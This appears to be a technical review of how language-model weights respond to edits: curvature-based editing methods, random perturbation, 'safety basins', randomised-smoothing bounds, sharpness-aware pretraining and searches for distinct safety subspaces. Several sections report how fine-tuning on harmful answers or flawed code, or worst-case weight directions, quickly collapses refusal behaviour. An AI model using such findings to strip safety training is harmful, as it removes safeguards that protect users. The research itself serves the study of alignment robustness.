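Ikram and colleagues found large capability losses for AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits to LLaMA, where Fang and colleagues had found none. Both groups measured MMLU, so the choice of tests can't fully explain the difference. Ikram and colleagues argue that making the edits succeed requires loosening AlphaEdit's cut-off so far that the null space becomes a poor approximation.

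For sequential edits, CrispEdit estimates the curvature of the loss on each batch of 100 facts after learning it, and adds this to a running average. This keeps later edits away from directions that matter for earlier batches or for the reference set. The method is sensitive to how it measures curvature. When Ikram and colleagues left the words of the question out of this calculation, success on ZsRE fell from 71% to 12%, even with larger batches, and they are not sure why.

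With 10,000 ZsRE facts learned at once, CrispEdit still reached 77.4% success on LLaMA, with an average capability loss of 1.9 points. AlphaEdit's success fell to 0.3%, and its GSM8K score fell to zero. A model can also be protected without using curvature. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer on 3,000 ZsRE facts reached 69.5% success with a capability loss of only 0.1 points, although success fell to 53.5% with 10,000 facts.

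The developer also has to tune the threshold γ by running tests, because the geometry ranks the directions but doesn't determine how many to forbid. On ZsRE, LLaMA kept its capabilities at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, but edit success fell from about 80% to 38% at the strictest. On CounterFact, a threshold of 0.5 was too loose, and the GSM8K score dropped from 73.5% to 43.5%. Ikram and colleagues used 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two datasets.

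### How far random changes can go

The same second-order reasoning can predict when a model breaks as someone distorts its weights. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, studied the task vector of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They multiplied a random share p of its entries by a number k and rescaled the others by

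(1 − kp) / (1 − p),

which keeps the expected change to each weight the same. With p = 0.5 and k = 0, for example, half the entries become zero and the rest double. A negative k reverses the sign of the chosen entries.

The errors this introduces are zero on average, so the slope term is too. Errors in different weights are independent, so interactions between weights also cancel on average. Only the curvature sᵢ along each separate weight remains, and if wᵢ is the original entry, the expected second-order rise in loss is

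½ I Σ sᵢwᵢ², where I = p(1 − k)² / (1 − p).

Tang and colleagues call I the *editing intensity*. It explains why reversing signs is riskier than deleting entries, since k = −1 gives four times the intensity of k = 0 for the same p. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy hardly changed up to an intensity of about 2 and then declined. Harder problems suffered first:

| Change to the task vector | Intensity | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
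|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8% | 58.6% |
| Delete 50% of entries | 1 | 90.2% | 58.2% |
| Delete 90% | 9 | 85.4% | 46.6% |
| Multiply 90% by −0.5 | 20.25 | 33.3% | 4.3% |

The kind of mistake changed too. At the lowest of these intensities, most wrong answers came from slips in a single step or in arithmetic. At the highest, 52% came from misunderstanding the problem, and another 17% degenerated into loops.

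The safe intensity depends on the model. Multiplying 90% of the entries by −0.5 lowered the GSM8K score of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct only from 91.3% to 86.7%. A developer can use intensity to rank changes to one model, but needs the curvature to predict the loss, and Tang and colleagues describe their analysis as a qualitative explanation rather than a tight prediction. The analysis also applies only to random changes, whereas training chooses the entries of a behaviour edit together, so their interactions need not cancel.

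### Flat directions that matter

CrispEdit assumes that directions of low curvature are unimportant for the model's capabilities, but G is an average over the reference set, so a direction can have low curvature and still matter for a few examples. If the loss on one example in 10,000 has a curvature of 100 along a direction, and the loss on the others has none, the average curvature is 0.01, the same as the flat direction in the two-weight model. An edit of length 1 along that direction raises the average loss by 0.005 and the loss on that example by 50. If the reference set has no examples of an ability, the curvature along a direction that ability depends on can be exactly zero.

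But many abilities don't need examples of their own. Ikram and colleagues varied the number of Wikipedia samples used for the projection while writing ZsRE facts into LLaMA. Without projection, GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.5% to 50.0%. With 10 samples it was 57.5%, and with 50 it was 74.0%, although the samples weren't chosen to cover mathematics. Solving these problems presumably uses many of the same directions as processing ordinary text.

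Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked at what the flat directions contain. They used K-FAC on about 20 million tokens of text to estimate the curvature of an OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights. In three of its layers, they kept the weight components that held 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They wanted to stop the model from reciting its training data, and largely succeeded, but it lost other abilities as well:

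| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Factual questions from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with a source to read | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

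In one GSM8K problem, the edited model's reasoning matched the original's word for word until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. The model lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. An average would have hidden much of this, since the mean score across 27 reasoning tasks, including object counting, fell by only 2.4 points.

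Merullo and colleagues attribute the pattern to averaging curvature over the data. Each memorised passage has high curvature, but in different directions from the others, so all of these directions look flat in the average. Mechanisms that many inputs share keep their curvature. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle why arithmetic depends on flat directions. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few inputs use.

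Deleting every flat component is much more drastic than moving a short distance along some of them. CrispEdit also changed different matrices in a different model and preserved GSM8K performance, so Merullo and colleagues' results don't show that it damages arithmetic. Their results do suggest testing an edited model on rare facts, which constraints based on average curvature protect least.

Ikram and colleagues report a test of this kind in their appendix. After CrispEdit made the CounterFact edits to LLaMA, the score for leaving facts about related subjects unchanged fell from 89.4% to 55.2%, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. The edits changed many facts they were not meant to change, even though they almost preserved the average capability score. AlphaEdit did far more damage on the five capability tests but scored 69.1% on related facts. On the other datasets, CrispEdit's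 score for related facts fell by 5.5 points (ZsRE) and rose by 11.9 (WikiBigEdit).

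## Flat regions around large models and a bound that covers every edit

AlphaEdit and CrispEdit protect a model's abilities by restricting the direction of the edit. If a large model's loss were flat in every direction, a developer would only have to keep the edit short. Large language models tolerate surprisingly large random changes to their weights, and a theorem limits the damage from an edit of a given length in any direction.

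Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four chat models (7 or 8 billion parameters each) along random directions and counted how many of 80 harmful requests each model refused at each point. The models refused as reliably as before up to a certain distance, a region the paper calls the "safety basin", and beyond it their refusal rate dropped abruptly. Capabilities, in their measurements, declined gradually from the original weights outwards, with no such plateau. They detected refusals by searching for keywords, which can mislead. For example, a LLaMA-2 model without safety training seemed to refuse some requests because it was repeating its instructions.

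### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues mapped more abilities in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, programming with HumanEval, and safety with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. On all four tests, each answer counts as a success or a failure.

For the random directions, they added independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at exactly 1 up to σ = 0.001, and the MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed the same up to 0.0015. Programming was more fragile, with the HumanEval score falling from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at σ = 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The basins grew with model size. A Qwen model with half a billion weights hardly had one, while the 32-billion-weight model's basins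 were nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, meaning the weight change of the same length that did the most harm. In that direction, every ability of all three models collapsed at the smallest distance the researchers plotted.

Two changes of the same length can differ this much because a random change spreads its length over billions of directions. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so noise with σ = 0.003 has a total length of about

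0.003 × √7,600,000,000 ≈ 260.

Random noise of length 260 typically has a component of only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen beforehand. If the model breaks when its weights move by 0.1 along one steep direction, such noise will almost never reveal this.

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuning directions from Qwen2.5-7B and scaled each to the same length as the random ones. The direction towards Qwen's own long-document version, which they treat as training on similar data, behaved like a random direction. The direction from one pass through Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, had a narrower basin with a sharper edge. The third direction came from ten training steps on harmful AdvBench answers. Safety collapsed quickly along it, while the other three scores stayed intact.

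They found the same split with gradients from two sets of programming examples, one with hidden security flaws and one without. MMLU scores were equally stable along both gradients, but the safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from the flawed code. A basin's width therefore depends on both the direction of the edit and the ability being tested.

### Why the scores are flat and the likelihood is not

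The basins appear only when answers are scored as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues instead used a test based on the probabilities the model gives to answers, the landscape was smooth and had no plateau. They say this is why Peng and colleagues saw capabilities decline gradually.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and noise lowers this to 60%. The right answer is still the most probable one, so a model that always picks the most probable answer still scores 1 on that question, but its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. If the noise grows until another answer becomes more probable, the score drops to 0.

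Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold doesn't fully explain the basins. They asked noised copies of Qwen2.5-7B for help with hacking a government database, with random sampling turned off so that only the noise in the weights could alter the output. The noise changed the wording of their answers, but all of them refused. This result doesn't remove the threshold, though, because a test that accepts many wordings of a refusal also doesn't register gradual changes until one of them crosses the threshold.

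Because the score is flat across the basin, an editor can't use it to distinguish a model in the middle from one near the edge, even though the second may fail after one more small edit.

### A bound from added noise

Chen and colleagues turn tolerance of noise into a guarantee with *randomised smoothing*, a technique that researchers first used to protect classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Let S(θ) be any score between 0 and 1. The *smoothed score* p(θ) is the average of S(θ + ε) over random noise ε with standard deviation σ in each weight. For every edit vector Δ,

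p(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ)) − ‖Δ‖/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Unlike the curvature bound for CrispEdit's kind of edit, this bound needs no assumption about the slope or curvature of the loss, and it holds however jagged the score is.

We can see why the bound works by picturing the noised models as a cloud of points around the original weights, with 90% of them giving safe answers. An edit moves the whole cloud. If the move is short compared with the cloud's width, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the new points are in places where the model was already safe.

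In the worst case, all the unsafe points lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the edit. If 90% of the cloud is on the safe side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. An edit of length σ straight towards it reduces that distance to 0.28 standard deviations, which leaves 61% of the cloud on the safe side. No other arrangement of the unsafe points gives a lower percentage, so the guaranteed score is 61%.

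In their main example, Qwen2.5-7B has a smoothed safety score of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. The theorem then gives:

| Length of the edit | Length divided by σ | Guaranteed smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.02 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the noise level as 0.01 and 0.03 for what seems to be the same test. The value of 0.003 fits its other measurements best, since the HumanEval score is already zero at 0.006.

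Random noise at this level is about 68,000 times as long as the edit at which the guarantee drops to 0.5. That edit has length 0.0038, which is almost too short to store. Developers often keep weights in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Moving a thousand such weights, out of 7.6 billion, to the next storable value would produce an edit of that length.

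### How long real edits are

The paper also gives the lengths of several real changes to models with about 7 billion weights. The last column compares them with 0.0038.

| Change to the weights | Length | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 | 65 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 | 820 |
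| Between Qwen's pretrained model and its chat model | 26 | 6,800 |
| From the chat model to the long-document version | 152 | 40,000 |
| From Qwen's mathematics model to a DeepSeek reasoning model | 359 | 93,000 |

The bound covers none of these updates. Chen and colleagues put the guaranteed length at 0.01, and even the shortest update is seven times as long. Keeping the guarantee at 0.5 for a length of 0.01 would require a smoothed score above 99.9%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that normal fine-tuning lies outside the guaranteed region.

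A somewhat wider basin would not be enough. To guarantee that a model scoring 0.9 would still score at least 0.5 after the shortest of these updates, the model would have to tolerate noise of about 0.055 per weight, nine times the level at which Qwen2.5-7B lost all its programming ability.

Chen and colleagues state that all common fine-tuning stays within the basin, based on the length of the random noise, which they put at 251. The DeepSeek model in their table is an exception. The comparison also assumes that fine-tuning does no more harm than a random change of the same length. The shortest update in the table came from training on harmful AdvBench answers, the kind of training that destroyed safety fastest.

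Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, tends to change the weights less than training on example answers. For two Qwen models, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) divided the total absolute change in the weights by the sum of their absolute values before and after training. This ratio was about 0.0014 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.0035 and 0.0094 after training on examples. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), most of the weights had a relative change of about 0.001 when reinforcement learning adjusted a whole model with 14 billion weights, and about 0.00015 when it used LoRA on one with 32 billion. If typical weights are around 0.02, an edit of length 0.0038 is about 0.000002 of the total length of Qwen2.5-7B's weights. By this rough comparison, even the LoRA update is about 70 times too long.

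The length of an update is also a poor guide to damage. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. They compared GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that follows gradients, with evolution strategies, which try random weight changes and step towards those that earn the highest reward. Both methods reached similar accuracy on the tasks, but after the fourth task the GRPO update had a length of 1.84 and the evolution update had a length of 173.

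Most of the longer update was a random walk. If N random changes contribute to each step, α is the step size and d is the number of weights, then after T steps a pure random walk has a length of about

α√(dT/N).

With Hoy and colleagues' settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 steps per task), this gives 87 after one task and 173 after four, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. The final update amounts to about 0.0027 per weight, similar to the noise in Chen and colleagues' example. It lowered the model's score by 3.7 percentage points on MMLU and raised it by 2.2 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The GRPO update, which was 94 times shorter, raised the MMLU score by 0.8 points and lowered the IFEval score by 1.3.

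When Hoy and colleagues lengthened both updates, scores on these tests fell faster per unit of length along the GRPO direction than along the evolution direction or a random one. GRPO preserves abilities because its updates are short, even though its directions are not especially safe.

Evolution strategies did more harm in a smaller model. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used them to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. The score fell by about 10% from its best value, and kept falling after the model had stopped improving at the puzzles. With GRPO, the score stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the length of the evolution updates, about a thousand times the length of GRPO's, and to the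 large share of weights the updates changed.

### What the bound leaves out

The guarantee covers the average of many noised models, but developers normally deploy one model without noise. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes the same mismatch for noise added to inputs, where the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original one.

The difference can be extreme. Suppose an edited model fails completely at its exact weights but works at every other setting of the weights. Its smoothed score is 100%, because random noise almost never leaves the weights unchanged. The certificate is valid, but a developer who deploys the edited weights without noise has a broken model.

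A developer could add noise before deployment, but at σ = 0.003 this lowers Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval score by eight points. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the noise only once and report that single draws performed about as well as the average. Their proof of this assumes a limit on how fast the score changes with the weights, but a right-or-wrong score changes in jumps.

The bound has another problem as a tool for behaviour edits. It applies to any score between 0 and 1, including the rate of the behaviour that the editor wants to remove. Suppose the noised model flatters its users in 90% of conversations, and the editor wants to reduce this to 10%. The edit must then be at least 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 times as long as σ. For an edit of that length, the theorem guarantees the following:

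| Smoothed capability score before the edit | Guaranteed score after it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 70% |

A wider basin doesn't improve these numbers. If σ doubles and all the smoothed scores stay the same, the theorem covers an edit twice as long, but removing the flattery also takes an edit at least twice as long. Chen and colleagues point out that the bound protects near-perfect abilities better than weaker ones, and infer that a model can learn more than it forgets. The table supports their point about near-perfect abilities, but Qwen2.5-7B scores only 84% on GSM8K and 76% on MMLU even without noise.

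### Noise as a ceiling on damage

Chen and colleagues also propose a more practical limit. They conjecture that benign fine-tuning, which is meant to improve the model, does no more damage than random noise. If so, a developer could measure the damage from noise and treat it as the most that benign fine-tuning would cause.

They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, adding fresh noise to the weights at every pretraining step so that the model learned to work despite it. After 300,000 steps, its loss on web text was 2.97, compared with 2.94 for a model trained in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss to 3.37 for the model trained with noise and 3.49 for the ordinary one. Measured by the rise in loss, forgetting was about a quarter lower with noise.

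This supports training with noise, but other results from the same experiments contradict the ceiling for weight changes of equal length. In a shorter run with ordinary training, noise of 0.02 per weight raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.68. Fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, raised it to 7.13, though it typically changed a weight by 0.0002, a hundredth as much as the noise did.

Resistance to noise also doesn't always predict which model will forget less. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with continuous dropout, which multiplies the network's activations by random factors. Under the strongest noise, this model's loss was 4.97, while the ordinary model's was 7.41. But after the longest fine-tuning on each of four datasets, its loss was higher than the ordinary model's, by 1.9 on C4 and by more on the others. A developer would therefore also want other predictors of forgetting,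 such as changes in the model's outputs.

### Does longer training make a model more robust?

Chen and colleagues report that the basin of their small model kept widening during pretraining. They suggest it may be worth continuing to train a model after its loss has nearly stopped improving, because its robustness to later fine-tuning may still grow.

Jacob Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then added the same amount of noise to each and measured perplexity on C4. The longer a model had trained, the more its perplexity rose. The same happened after fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Because longer training also improved the models before noise was added, perplexity after the noise first fell with more pretraining,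 then rose.

Chen and colleagues measured how far the weights could move before the curve left its flat part, while Jacob Springer and colleagues measured how much perplexity rose at a fixed noise level. A model's right-or-wrong scores can also stay flat while its perplexity rises, particularly if long training has made it confident in its answers.

Chen and colleagues' model was also trained on less data for its size, about 160 tokens per weight, compared with more than 4,000 for a 30-million-weight model trained on 128 billion tokens. It may not have reached the stage at which extra training starts to hurt. This could explain the disagreement if basin width reflects the loss after noise, but not if it reflects how much the noise raises the loss, because that rise grew from the start of training in Jacob Springer and colleagues' experiments.

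They also analyse a simple network in which the rise is easy to calculate. It multiplies its input by two matrices of size d × d and learns the features of its task one after another, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength s removes an error of s². It also makes the network more sensitive, because noise of size γ in each weight now adds an error of 2dγ²s. The total error after noise therefore changes by about

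(2dγ² − s)s.

If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 1 removes an error of 1 and adds 0.1, so the noised network improves. Learning a feature of strength 0.05 removes 0.0025 and adds 0.005, so the noised network gets worse even though the original improves. Real language models are not linear, but the example shows how a model can gain ability and become more fragile in the same training step.

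The evidence from larger models is mixed. OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, did over 2% worse on several tests after instruction training when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The two versions came from different points in one training run, so their learning rates also differed. Jacob Springer and colleagues removed that difference in their small models. They saw no harm in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the harm in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500.

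### Pretraining for flatness

If fragility comes from curvature, developers could reduce the curvature before editing. In May 2026, some of the same researchers tested this with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, or SAM. At each training step, SAM first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours regions where nearby weights also have low loss.

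Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, first compared SAM with AdamW, the standard optimiser, on models of 20 to 150 million weights. They measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning, and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. In the most striking case, after fine-tuning on computer code, the loss rose by about 0.1 with SAM instead of 0.5 with AdamW, which is 80% less forgetting. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models that had the same loss before fine-tuning, so the benefit was not simply the effect of a shorter pretraining run.

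They then took an OLMo-2 model with a billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the usual recipe. The SAM version started slightly worse, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 instead of 43.2. But after both versions were trained on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, its score fell 31% less than the usual version's. It fell 22% less after training on another mathematics dataset and 35% less after training on a set of general instructions. Watts and colleagues found no improvement after training on texts about music, and don't know why. When they compressed the weights to four bits each, the SAM version's score fell 40% less.

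These experiments are also relevant to the dispute over training length. With AdamW, the small models became more sensitive as pretraining went on, and curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose, as Jacob Springer and colleagues would predict. Curvature rose more slowly with SAM, so the effect of long training in these models depends partly on the optimiser.

Watts and colleagues checked whether the quadratic formula explained the forgetting. For a model with 60 million weights fine-tuned on code, it usually predicted more forgetting than they observed, so it worked as a rough upper limit. This limit became looser with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning learning rates.

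SAM had less consistent results in the tests by Chen and colleagues. A mild setting reduced forgetting on C4 after short fine-tuning but not after the longest runs. Chen and colleagues compared models whose weights had moved the same distance, whereas Watts and colleagues compared models that had learned the same amount. The second comparison is more useful to someone editing a model, who needs a certain change in behaviour and can accept however far the weights move to produce it.

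### Specialists near the original weights

A model's performance can change a good deal within a basin. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, added noise with σ = 0.005 to each copy, and compared the copies with the original. On GSM8K, none of the copies matched the original at half a billion weights, while 64% did at least as well at 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

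The copies that did best on one task were usually not the best on others. Gan and Isola ranked the copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and ordering the sentences of a story, and the rankings agreed less in larger models. They describe the copies as specialists that gain on one task and lose on others. But their measure of disagreement mainly shows that success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another. This is weaker than showing that each gain causes a loss, and it fits Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's calculation that selecting random changes for one task leaves unrelated directions unchanged on average.

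Some of this specialisation is superficial. Using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gan and Isola chose the best 50 of 3,000 noised copies and combined their answers to each GSM8K question by vote, which raised accuracy to 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from questions it had got wrong.

They reproduced the effect in a small network that learns to continue curves. When they pretrained it on many kinds of curve, its noised copies continued the same input in many different ways, but when they pretrained it only on straight lines, nearly all the copies continued the input as a straight line. The variety among a model's noised copies therefore seems to come from variety in its training data, and large language models train on very varied data.

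Gan and Isola point out that pretraining minimises an average loss over many tasks, so its landscape can be flat where the landscapes of individual tasks are not. Chen and colleagues found that the programming score of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model had already halved at noise of 0.005 per weight, the level at which many copies of the largest Qwen model improved at mathematics.

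## Whether safety behaviour has its own directions in the weights

Limits on the direction or length of an edit are useful only if an edit within them can still make the model safer. This would be easiest if safety had directions in the weights that no general skill used. A developer could then teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by moving its weights only along those directions, or protect its refusals by keeping later edits away from them. Nobody has shown that such directions exist, and in a search across five models, the directions that mattered most to safety also mattered to mathematical skill. Developers can still reduce the damage from safety training by avoiding a few directions that matter to known skills, which is easier than finding directions that matter only to safety.

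### Evidence for separate directions

Researchers have found small sets of weights that matter far more to a model's refusals than to its general skill. If refusals depend on so few weights, a very small edit might add them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on three reasoning models (which write out a long chain of thought before answering) with 7 to 14 billion weights.

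They trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals. Training all the weights made the models safe but worse at reasoning, and in most layers of the largest model the change spread over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. They then used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the edit can shift a layer's output along only one direction. These rank-1 edits made the models about as safe as full training did, and scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals.

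One direction per layer is therefore enough to teach refusals, but the same direction may also serve other purposes. Whether LoRA avoids damaging a skill also depends on the skill. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to preserve instruction-following in an ordinary chat model, LoRA no longer avoided the damage. They explain this with a linear model in which any rank beyond what the new task needs harms an old skill, and harms it more if the skill uses few dimensions. They left out jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals.

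In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) limit the direction of safety training by applying AlphaEdit's constraint during reinforcement learning. Their projection largely preserves how each layer responds to its inputs on general tasks. They report better results than rival methods on seven safety tests, with almost no loss on seven general ones.

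They also prove that a small enough projected step never makes the safety objective worse. This would hold even if the projection removed the whole gradient, because a zero step leaves the objective unchanged, so the theorem can't show that safety is separable from general skill. The evidence for separability is that the models became safer in the experiments.

### A search for safety subspaces in five models

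Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety directions in three Qwen and two Llama models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They started from two weight changes that should contain such directions: the difference between a developer's pretrained model and its aligned release, and the difference between the pretrained model and a copy they fine-tuned only on safe answers.

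They split each matrix of these differences by *singular value decomposition*. This writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each made of an output direction, an input direction and a strength. The k strongest output directions, collected in a matrix U, span the candidate safety subspace. For any later update Δ, the part inside the subspace is

UUᵀΔ,

and the rest is Δ − UUᵀΔ.

They added two controls to test whether the effect was specific to this subspace or also occurred in others of the same size. One used k directions chosen at random from the same decomposition, and the other used directions from the decomposition of a random matrix.

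In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update that lay inside a subspace. The subspaces all captured about the same share of an update's squared length, whether the update was useful or harmful, but the strongest directions had more effect on behaviour. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Mathematics is accuracy on GSM8K, and harm is a language model's rating of answers to harmful requests, from 1 to 5.

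| Model | Maths, before → after full update | Maths, strongest quarter | Maths, random quarter | Harm, before → after full update | Harm, strongest quarter | Harm, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
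| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify whatever the model is learning, good or bad. The table mostly supports this, but the effects on harm and mathematics are not equal in every model. In Llama 2, the strongest quarter accounted for 36% of the rise in harm, compared with 10% for the random quarter. For mathematics, the shares were 40% and 30%. This could be a weak sign that harm is more concentrated in these directions, or just noise, since a one-point difference on GSM8K is within the test's sampling error.

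The second experiment was closer to a real problem, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on useful data that contains some harmful examples and wants to filter out the harm afterwards. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture with 20% harmful answers and then removed parts of the update. In Llama 2, the full update raised the mathematics score from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. Removing half the directions, whether alignment or random ones, lowered mathematics to 25% or 26% and harm to between 2.09 and 2.15. In the largest Qwen model, harm fell from 1.96 to between 1.46 and 1.60, but mathematics fell from 81% to about 75%, almost back to its level before training. Removing the alignment directions reduced mathematical skill faster than removing random ones, but did not reduce harm any faster.

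The third experiment looked for safety directions that the first two might have missed. Harmful training undoes alignment, so if safety had its own subspace, harmful updates and alignment updates should share it. To measure how much two updates share, the researchers took the strongest directions of each, Q₁ and Q₂, and computed

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but harmful and alignment updates were never the most similar pair, in any layer of any model. Harmful updates were closer to mathematics updates. This could be because both started from the aligned model and used the same training settings. That explanation doesn't work so well for the models trained only on safe answers, where the safety update overlapped most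 with the mathematics update.

The last experiment compared activations instead of weights. The researchers ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text. If harmful prompts had their own region of activation space, activations from the two harmful datasets should overlap most with each other. In some models, one harmful dataset overlapped more with the mathematics dataset than with the other harmful one.

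Switching the alignment method to DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, gave the same results, and so did filtering single layers. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed, so filtering had not simply broken them or made them refuse everything.

### What a linear test can miss

Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only linear subspaces. Safety could depend on a combination of weights that no fixed set of directions captures, as with the curved valley described earlier. They also note that their results are compatible with experiments that switch refusals on or off by adding or removing one direction in a model's activations. Such a direction can control refusals in one model without being unique to safety or surviving further training.

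Another gap is that the projection filters a layer's outputs regardless of the inputs that trigger them. Suppose a useful update is uaᵀ and a harmful one is ubᵀ, where a and b are perpendicular. Both push the layer's output along u, the first for inputs like a and the second for inputs like b. Removing u removes both updates, while a filter on the input side could remove only the harmful one. The greater-than-chance overlap in the activation experiment makes such a clean split less likely, but a partial one is still possible.

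### What alignment training costs

Before anyone tested for safety subspaces, developers had noticed that making a model more helpful and harmless could make it worse at other things. They called this effect an *alignment tax*. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured it in a model with 3 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

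They compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising distance from the original weights, LoRA, and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered reward somewhat, and averaging gave the best compromise. Averaging also beat mixing in pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, although the mix used up to four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. That was still only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

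Averaging is the interpolation described earlier, so it applies only part of the edit. Lin and colleagues found that the best fraction differed between layers. When they averaged only the first third of the layers, both reward and general skill improved. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, averaging with a different fraction for each third raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. They say their method reduces the alignment tax but doesn't eliminate it.

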